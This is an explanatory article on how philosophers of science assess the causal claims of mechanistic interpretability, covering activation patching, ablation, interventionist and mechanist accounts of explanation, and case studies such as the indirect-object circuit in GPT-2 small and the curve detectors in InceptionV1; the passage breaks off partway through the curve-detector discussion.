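# Philosophers' assessments of the causal claims of mechanistic interpretability

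## What do these experiments do, and what do philosophers mean by a causal explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal causal workings. Its practitioners change some of the numbers inside a network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and see what happens to the output. From the results they infer which parts of the network matter and what those parts do. The name was first used for work on image-recognition networks, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), and now covers language models as well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define the field as one that looks for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, instead of relying only on correlations between inputs and outputs, and that aims mainly at scientific understanding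 for researchers and developers.

Philosophers of science have long studied what an experiment must show to support a causal claim, and several have turned to mechanistic interpretability, often as supporters. They ask what a researcher can conclude from a result. If changing one part of a network changes its answer, she may have found where something happens, what the part does, how the whole process works, or only a way of changing the answer.

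### Inside a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and produces a new list. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, so they differ from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. A further step converts the logits into probabilities.

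Nearly all recent language models are Transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At the last word of a sentence, for example, a head may attend mostly to the subject and copy information from there. An MLP block processes the information at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers read. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion weights, so nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them.

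### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To test whether a model's sixth layer carries information about grammatical number, for example, a researcher feeds the model several thousand sentences, labels each one by whether its subject is singular or plural, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the sixth layer's activations alone. Then she tests it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from that layer. Probing changes nothing in the network, so Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class its results as evidence of association. Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers later adopted it.

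In ablation, the experimenter changes the network by removing or neutralising a component to see what the network can no longer do, much as neuroscientists learn from brain lesions. Millière and Buckner recount in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually. Later researchers targeted units that they suspected of having a particular function. The rest of the network still takes input from the missing component, so the experimenter has to choose a value to put in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, while mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

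Removing a component may disturb several kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the activations contain the information that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a fact about a location. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another input, which the experimenter chooses to control what varies. For example, patching from an Italian version of the sentence traces where the model handles language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" traces where it handles the landmark.

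Millière and Buckner explain the procedure with capital cities. It goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is". It outputs "Paris". Save, or cache, its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on "The capital of Germany is". It outputs "Berlin". This is the corrupted run, "corrupted" only in the sense that the prompt no longer calls for the answer under study.
3. Run the Germany prompt again. When the calculation reaches one chosen component, say head 9 in layer 16, overwrite its activation with the cached value from the France run. Everything downstream computes as usual, but from the altered value. This is the patched run.
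4. Compare the patched run with the corrupted run and measure how far "Paris" has come back.

In Millière and Buckner's illustration the patched model outputs "Paris" although its prompt names Germany. More often the output lands somewhere between the two unpatched runs, and researchers need a number for how far it moved. A common choice starts from the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin". With invented values, the three runs might look like this:

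| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Berlin" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (France prompt) | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| Corrupted (Germany prompt) | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Patched (Germany prompt, one head from the France run) | 14.5 | 13.5 | +1 |

The usual normalised score divides the change that the patch made by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1-(-4)}{6-(-4)} = \frac{5}{10} = 0.5$$

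A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. In the example, one head closed half the gap. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise in this way, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the same fraction, written as a percentage. Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. If the patch had lowered the difference to −5, the score would have been −0.1, meaning that the head's France value worked against "Paris". The researcher searches a network by repeating the procedure for every head, or for every layer and position, and plotting the scores as a map.

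The number depends on the experimenter's choices, including the choice of metric. If "Paris" and "Berlin" were the only possible answers, the logit differences above would correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of about 0.998, 0.018 and 0.731, and the same patch would score 0.73 instead of 0.5. As a logit increases, the probability rises steeply in the middle of its range and flattens at the ends. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point, and they trust the logit difference most when metrics give different results.

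The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some swap a word, as with France and Germany, and others add random noise to the numbers that encode the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared these methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, by patching several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak in the scores around layer 16, which nearly disappeared with word swaps. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

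A patch can also run in either direction. The France example copies clean values into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter runs the France prompt, overwrites the head's value with its value from the Germany prompt, and checks whether "Paris" disappears. This tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that the two results can differ. Suppose component C works only when components A and B both have their clean values. Denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, and noising A alone has no effect because B still has its clean value.

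### Causes as handles

A network is a calculation, so we can write it as a set of equations and describe each experiment as a change to them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on evaluating causal claims about networks, gives a small example with three equations. The first computes H₁, the activations of one hidden layer, from the input X. The second computes H₂, the activations of the next layer, from H₁ alone, and the third computes the output Y from H₂ alone. Setting a neuron in H₂ to zero replaces its part of the second equation with a constant. Patching replaces the value of H₂, or of some of its neurons, with the value from another run. If the experimenter patches all of H₂ from the France run, Y must be the same as it was for France, because Y depends only on H₂. The score is then 1 whatever the network has learned. Intermediate scores arise when she patches only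 part of a layer.

Interventionism, an account of causation whose best-known version is James Woodward's, fits such equations closely. It holds that a cause is something one could in principle use to change its effect. As Millière and Buckner formulate it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. Whether X is a direct cause therefore depends on which variables one includes. In the three-equation network, H₁ is not a direct cause of Y, because changing H₁ does not affect Y while H₂ stays fixed. H₁ would count as a direct cause if one described the same network without H₂.

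Whether an experiment can show causation depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on the storm, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it. Moving the dial by hand should reveal this, since moving it does not affect the weather. But if an experimenter checks the air pressure first and sets the dial to match, the reading will still predict the storm. Similarly, patients given a useless drug may recover because being treated cheers them up, even though the drug itself did nothing.

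Woodward's conditions on an intervention rule out both cases. The intervention must replace X's usual causes in setting its value. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect does. It also must not result from something that affects Y by such a route, as happens when the experimenter looks at the air pressure. Finally, it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y. Patching meets the first condition by construction, since the component's inputs no longer determine its activation.

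From this follows a definition of the size of a causal effect. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = x) stands for setting X to the value x, as opposed to finding it there. For a deterministic system, the effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is

$$Y_{do(X=x),\,B} - Y_{do(X=x'),\,B}$$

The numerator of the patching score has this form. It is the output with the head set to its France value minus the output with the head at its Germany value, with the rest of the run on the Germany prompt as the background. The denominator only rescales the result.

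Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder of causal questions to sort interpretability results, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. Whether some activations predict refusal is a question about association. Whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses is a question about intervention. Questions on the third rung are about a single past case, such as what change in its activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that it complied with.

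Woodward treats explanation in the same way as causation. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he holds that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed under different conditions. On this view, even a single fact about what makes a difference can explain something.

### Mechanisms

Philosophers known as the new mechanists start from how biologists explain, and they usually require an explanation to do more than identify a difference-maker. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their standard example is a signal passing between nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, the molecules drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, and that cell's electrical state changes.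 The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The organisation includes how close the cells are and the order of the steps.

On this view, describing the mechanism of a phenomenon explains the phenomenon. Machamer and colleagues add that if a mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for a definite activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for. A part's function is what its activity contributes to the whole, as the heart's pumping contributes to the delivery of oxygen.

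Many rival definitions followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal, widely accepted one: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. The entry also describes where mechanists require more than a difference-maker. Citing smoking can explain a case of lung cancer without describing what links the two, but an explanation of how a system does something has to give information about its internal causal structure.

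The two accounts overlap in practice, since many mechanists use interventions to say what it is for one part to act on another. Carl Craver, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, proposed a test for whether a part of a system belongs to its mechanism. The part passes if some ideal intervention on it changes what the whole system does, and some ideal intervention on what the system does changes the part. A head in a network would pass if altering it changed the answers about capitals and setting the network to answer about capitals changed what the head does. The proposal has drawn objections, partly because a whole and its parts are not separate things that one can vary independently. Many philosophers now read it as an account of the evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, not of what belonging to a mechanism is.

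Williams and colleagues take "mechanistic" in mechanistic interpretability to have this philosophical sense. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies the vocabulary to an image-recognition network. The starting condition is the trained network together with an image. The entities are neurons, filters and layers, and their activities include scanning the image for patterns and passing on only strong signals. The process ends with a probability for each possible label. Millière and Buckner warn that some descriptions only look explanatory. An entire language model could be written as a single enormous mathematical function, and the formula would be correct, but it would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a given context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for the mistake of settling questions about causal organisation with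 a phrase such as "it only predicts the next token".

### Taking a system apart and putting it back together

Interpretability researchers look for mechanisms with a strategy similar to the one that William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described for biology in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). The strategy involves decomposing the system. A structural decomposition divides the system into physical or architectural parts, and a functional decomposition divides its task into smaller operations. For the capital-city prompts, a functional decomposition might list three operations: looking up facts about the country, moving the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, and turning it into the next word. A structural decomposition would list layers, heads and MLP blocks.

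Localization then links an operation to a part. In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, his account of the book, Ylikoski stresses that such links are hypotheses and that their failure can be instructive. The simplest kind, direct localization, assigns a whole capacity to a single part, as in popular science descriptions of a "centre" in the brain. This may identify what produces an effect, but how the part produces it still has to be explained one level down. Complex localization keeps dividing the task until each small operation can be assigned to its own part. The strategy assumes that the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that the behaviour of a subsystem's components depends more on what happens within that subsystem than on what passes between subsystems.

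Recomposition reverses the process by assembling the identified parts and operations into a working model. Rabiza, following Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, treats this as an optional stage of discovery. The closest counterpart in interpretability is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers judge a circuit partly by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated test. A related but more abstract approach, causal abstraction, matches a simple step-by-step description to the network's detailed computation.

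Interpretability researchers often use "localization" in a weaker sense than Bechtel and Richardson do. Zhang and Nanda use it to mean identifying the components that matter for a behaviour, which does not yet assign an operation to any of them.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about a network's internals fall into four kinds, which are easy to confuse because a single experiment may prompt all of them. The table gives an example of each, using a hypothetical attention head, head 9 in layer 16 ("head 16.9").

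| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | A behaviour depends on a particular part of the network. | "The model's answers about capital cities depend on head 16.9." |
| Causal role | A part performs a stated function in producing the behaviour. | "Head 16.9 carries the capital's name from the country's position in the prompt to the last position." |
| Mechanism | Stated parts, activities and organisation together produce the behaviour. | "Early MLP blocks look up the capital at the country's position, head 16.9 carries it to the last position, and the final layers turn it into a high logit." |
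| Control | Changing a part changes the behaviour in a desired, predictable way. | "Overwriting head 16.9's output with its value from the France prompt makes the model answer 'Paris' whichever country the prompt names." |

The mechanism sentence includes the causal-role sentence as one of its steps, while the localization sentence leaves open what the head does. The control sentence gives a change and its result but not the head's function. Researchers make control claims when they steer a model, by adding or amplifying an activation pattern while it runs, or edit it, by changing a few of its weights.

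## Does finding where a behaviour changes show what the part does?

Suppose a researcher patches every head in a model in turn, and head 16.9 closes half the gap between the France and Germany prompts. She can claim that the model's answer depends on that head, but not yet that the head carries the capital's name to the end of the prompt. It might instead carry the country's name, which later layers convert into a capital, or only a marker of where in the prompt the country appears. To choose between these possibilities, she needs evidence about what the head reads and writes.

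Results that look negative are even harder to interpret. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers looking for mechanisms usually alter parts one at a time to learn what each contributes. When two parts back each other up, or work only together, this method can make a part that contributes appear to do nothing.

### Two components, four results

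The smallest circuits in which this happens are Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up ones, where a behaviour needs both of two components (A AND B) or only one of them (A OR B). In the table, 1 means a component is on, as both are in the clean run, and 0 means it is off, as both are in the corrupted run. The experimenter either restores A alone in the corrupted run or ablates A alone in the clean run.

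| Circuit | Experiment | A | B | Result | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | Restore A | 1 | 0 | Behaviour returns | A is sufficient while B is off. |
| A OR B | Ablate A | 0 | 1 | No change | The behaviour does not need A while B is on. |
| A AND B | Restore A | 1 | 0 | No change | A is not sufficient while B is off. |
| A AND B | Ablate A | 0 | 1 | Behaviour disappears | The behaviour needs A while B is on. |

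Two of the four experiments leave the output unchanged, and a researcher who ran only those would wrongly leave A out of both circuits. On Woodward's account A is a cause in both, because changing A changes the output for at least one setting of B. The other two experiments do change the output, but restoring A in the OR circuit does not show that the network normally relies on A alone, and ablating A in the AND circuit does not show that A computes the answer. The same experiments on B would give the same four results, so if A carried the country's name and B carried the fact that the question concerns a capital, a reader could not tell from the table which was which.

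Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Ablating either one breaks the behaviour. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron alone brings the behaviour back. Someone who ran only the restoring experiments would place the whole behaviour in the neuron, although the neuron's clean value depends on the head's output.

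Running both experiments on each component helps to tell the circuits apart, and ablating A and B together reveals the OR circuit directly. But it is hard to know which components to ablate together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a researcher could test all 10,296 pairs one by one, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets.

Philosophers of causation call the OR circuit a case of overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If either of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one throw at a time would identify neither throw as a cause. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies both cases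 to neural networks and argues that experiments on single components will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller adds that causes in networks usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect, and that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, though researchers had found preemption.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a complete set of correct ablation results may explain very little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so a method's results can be checked against how the chip actually works. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks each of its 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as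 the chip's behaviours.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a processor and checked whether it could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of a few hundred more stopped some games but not others. The transistors make up simple devices, such as circuits that add two digits, and none is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that a transistor only Donkey Kong needs is a Donkey Kong transistor. An engineer explains the processor by describing how it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends stored numbers to the unit that does arithmetic. The list of necessary transistors doesn't describe any of these steps, and it is unlikely to hold for a fourth game.

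Jonas and Kording partly blame the choice of behaviours. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single piece of arithmetic. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain, but interpretability researchers can write thousands of prompts that differ in one respect.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known attempt to do so is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The prompts in this task name two people and then repeat one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

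They found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token | Copies information about "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Detects the repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
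| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues located the heads with path patching, which replaces a head's value but lets the change reach only chosen later components. The replacement values came from the same sentences with three unrelated names. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, so the output depended on them. This did not establish what the heads did, so the researchers ran different experiments. They found that the heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. They also calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time,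 against less than 20% for an average head. These results support the label "name mover".

Another experiment tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on which name is repeated or where it first appeared. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed only the position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. The heads therefore mainly pass on a position, which a score for their importance could not have shown.

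If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, as the account holds, then repeating the other name should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This comes close to a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

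The researchers tested the circuit's faithfulness by mean-ablating everything outside it. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better, even though it leaves out heads the researchers had already found.

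They therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results were close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets that left a gap of 3.09, which happens also to be 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was still missing part of what the network uses to do the task.

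The researchers discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all the name movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such arrangements systematically in the same model. They searched for circuits by ablating and by restoring, then compared the two sets of connections. Connections found only by ablating belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both have effects that add up.

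When the gates were matched to the seven classes, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. How parts interact can therefore be evidence of what they do. The sorting depends on the two searches returning about the same number of connections, because otherwise some additive connections look like AND or OR gates. The combined method found more complete circuits but hardly changed the faithfulness score, since a circuit needs only one branch of an OR gate to reproduce the model's output.

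### What a faithfulness score measures

The 87% figure also comes from one way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices an experimenter has to make, including whether to ablate whole heads or only particular connections, which values to substitute, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

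They then tested the IOI circuit again. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing the average with values from another prompt lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favours the wrong name. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specified connections at specified positions, had a median score well above 100%. Even under the original method, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

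An interventionist should expect some of this variation, because a causal effect depends on the two values compared, so changing the replacement value changes which effect is measured. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, whereas zero ablation destroys it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model chooses between names.

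They illustrate this with a tiny transformer built to run a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's in the text so far. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Patching in activations from another input preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the connection, but replacing them with zeros erases it, so the circuit must include the connection. Neither circuit is wrong, so a localization claim is incomplete until the researcher states what she replaced the activations with. Other sources of variation are harder to defend. For example, averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave much higher scores than taking the percentage of the averages.

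This sensitivity has persisted in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, tested circuits for a task involving Python documentation. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different patching methods and metrics each pick out a different incomplete subset of the IOI heads.

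Some researchers now report two scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(M) is the full model's performance, m(C) its performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) its performance with everything ablated. Completeness measures what remains when the experimenter ablates the circuit itself. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. In the OR example, a circuit containing only A gets a perfect 1 for faithfulness, but ablating it leaves B to produce the behaviour, and the completeness score exposes the omission. Both scores still depend on the choice of ablation, which in this case is mean ablation.

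### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout.

They used 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer contributes to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. When they ablated one attention layer, a later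 attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that adds 10 to the logit might lower it by only 3.

One can argue against all explanations that locate a behaviour in one part of a network. If other layers can take over a function, the behaviour does not belong to any particular place, and naming a place describes only one of several routes to the same output. McGrath and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible, or the layers that compensate for its loss.

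Whether an explanation should include the backups depends on its purpose. Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's would otherwise have broken it. Likewise, the name movers copy the name in an ordinary run, so an explanation of that run can leave the backups out. An explanation of why the model names the indirect object so reliably has to include them, and so does any plan to remove the ability. The backups can be found despite self-repair. Unlike a damaged brain, which can reorganise itself, an ablated network keeps the same weights, and its later heads only respond to different inputs. Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out the name movers and searching again. Compensation is also usually partial, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so ablating an important component still tends to have a visible, though smaller, effect.

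More recent work suggests that compensation also occurs in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, which means each layer partly cancelled what the previous one added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

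This complicates causal-role claims more than localization claims. A researcher who labels a layer by what it writes may be describing content that the next layer removes. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so it casts no direct doubt on the IOI circuit, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models are organised the same way.

### Circuits that every task shares

A circuit can be necessary for a task without containing anything particular to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and exam questions, from five models. For most tasks, the circuits met the usual standard, because ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of components of the same size and type.

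Then they ablated the circuits of the other tasks. With one common method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other circuits did on average. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. These shared components resemble the 1,560 transistors that every game needed in order to start.

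Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific. A task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than other tasks' circuits, depending on the search method. But the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, so they hardly describe how the model performs the task in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the first method's circuits for different tasks.

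Li and Subramani point out that the overlap may be real, since a model may use the same general-purpose operations for many tasks. The localization claim would then be true, but the block's role would be general, such as storing knowledge or preparing tokens for later layers. Calling such a block part of "the addition circuit" would wrongly imply that its specific function is addition.

### Changing the part and engaging the whole

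All these ablations test how changing a part affects the whole. Craver's test, mutual manipulability, also requires changing what the whole does and observing the effect on the part. A neuroscientist might damage a mouse's hippocampus and find that the mouse can no longer learn a maze, then put an intact mouse in the maze and record what its hippocampus does. For a language model, the second step is to give it prompts that call for the behaviour and matched prompts that do not, and check whether the part responds differently.

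Of the circuit studies discussed here, Wang and colleagues come closest to showing both where a behaviour changes and what the parts do. Patching the name movers changes the answer. When the sentence repeats a name, the name movers attend mainly to the indirect object, and this preference weakens when the researchers patch the S-inhibition heads with values from sentences in which no name repeats. They also found that, on random sequences, the duplicate-token heads attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token when there is one.

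The other studies each leave out one half. Jonas and Kording's lesions test only the effect of the part on the whole. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers on factual prompts but not on matched prompts that required no factual recall. Patrawala and colleagues varied the text as well as the layers and found more corrections on numbers and punctuation than on ordinary words. However, they did not tie the corrections to a particular behaviour that a mechanism could belong to.

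In a network, the second half of the test is easy to pass. Almost any change of prompt alters almost every activation, so nearly every component would pass unless the experimenter looks for the specific change that its supposed role predicts. Even passing both halves does not settle what a component does. The negative name movers respond to the names and affect the answer, so they seem to be parts of the mechanism, yet they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues can only speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident. The backup name movers could fail the test despite having a role, since ablating them should matter little while the name movers are intact.

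The evidence for the heads' roles is also uneven within this circuit. For the name movers, it includes the attention patterns, the copying test and the patching results. Wang and colleagues omitted, for lack of time, several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, including a check of whether the duplicate-token heads copy position information.

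## What did Kästner and Crook conclude from the curve-detector circuit?

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, think that explaining how any complex network works will require coordinating several kinds of experiment, as Wang and colleagues had to when they studied what the name movers do. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), they support the field and want its researchers to work as life scientists do. Their main example is a curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier. The researchers who found the circuit also rebuilt it by hand, and Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilt version as strong evidence that the explanation is right.

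### Explaining a decision or explaining a system

Researchers in explainable AI mostly develop separate methods and match each one to a situation that calls for an explanation. Kästner and Crook call this a divide-and-conquer strategy. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single classification to show which input features influenced it most. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the outcome, so a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have led to approval.

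Kästner and Crook accept that these methods often give people what they need. But neither method describes how the network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so neither helps predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar input. Applying more methods one by one does not solve this, because the results stay unconnected. They compare the methods to EEG, which measures the brain's electrical potentials but cannot reveal its structure. Kästner and Crook want "holistic" explanations that capture the whole functional structure of a trained model.

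They describe the goal with a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to someone who does not know its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the robust patterns that underlie its behaviour and matter for what that person wants to find out. The same network can therefore be opaque to a developer looking for the source of an error and clear enough to a customer. Such an element can be a neuron or a layer, but it can also be a set of connections that formed during training and that no programmer specified.

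Scientists find such elements through what Kästner and Crook call a pattern recognition practice, meaning the scientists' own work rather than what a classifier does with images. A research community with shared concepts, tools and skills looks for non-random arrangements in a system. It decomposes the behaviour, localizes each sub-function in a part and sometimes recomposes the system. Each of these activities consists of small operations, such as measuring one activation. Members of the community also follow norms of combining several sources of evidence, ruling out rival explanations and revising their hypotheses as results come in. Kästner and Crook argue that this organisation distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from other work on explainable AI, though the methods may be the same.

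### Ten neurons in InceptionV1

Kästner and Crook's example comes from a series of articles in the online journal Distill, in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A neuron in this network is a small filter that slides across the image, and its activation at each position measures how well that patch matches the filter. In the network's fifth convolutional layer, called 3b, ten neurons respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. InceptionV1's developers trained it only to sort photographs into categories, and the curve detectors formed during that training.

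Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, began with feature visualisation, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts an image's pixels step by step to find the image that activates a neuron most strongly. For the curve neurons, the procedure always ended in a curve, even when the researchers rewarded it for producing varied images.

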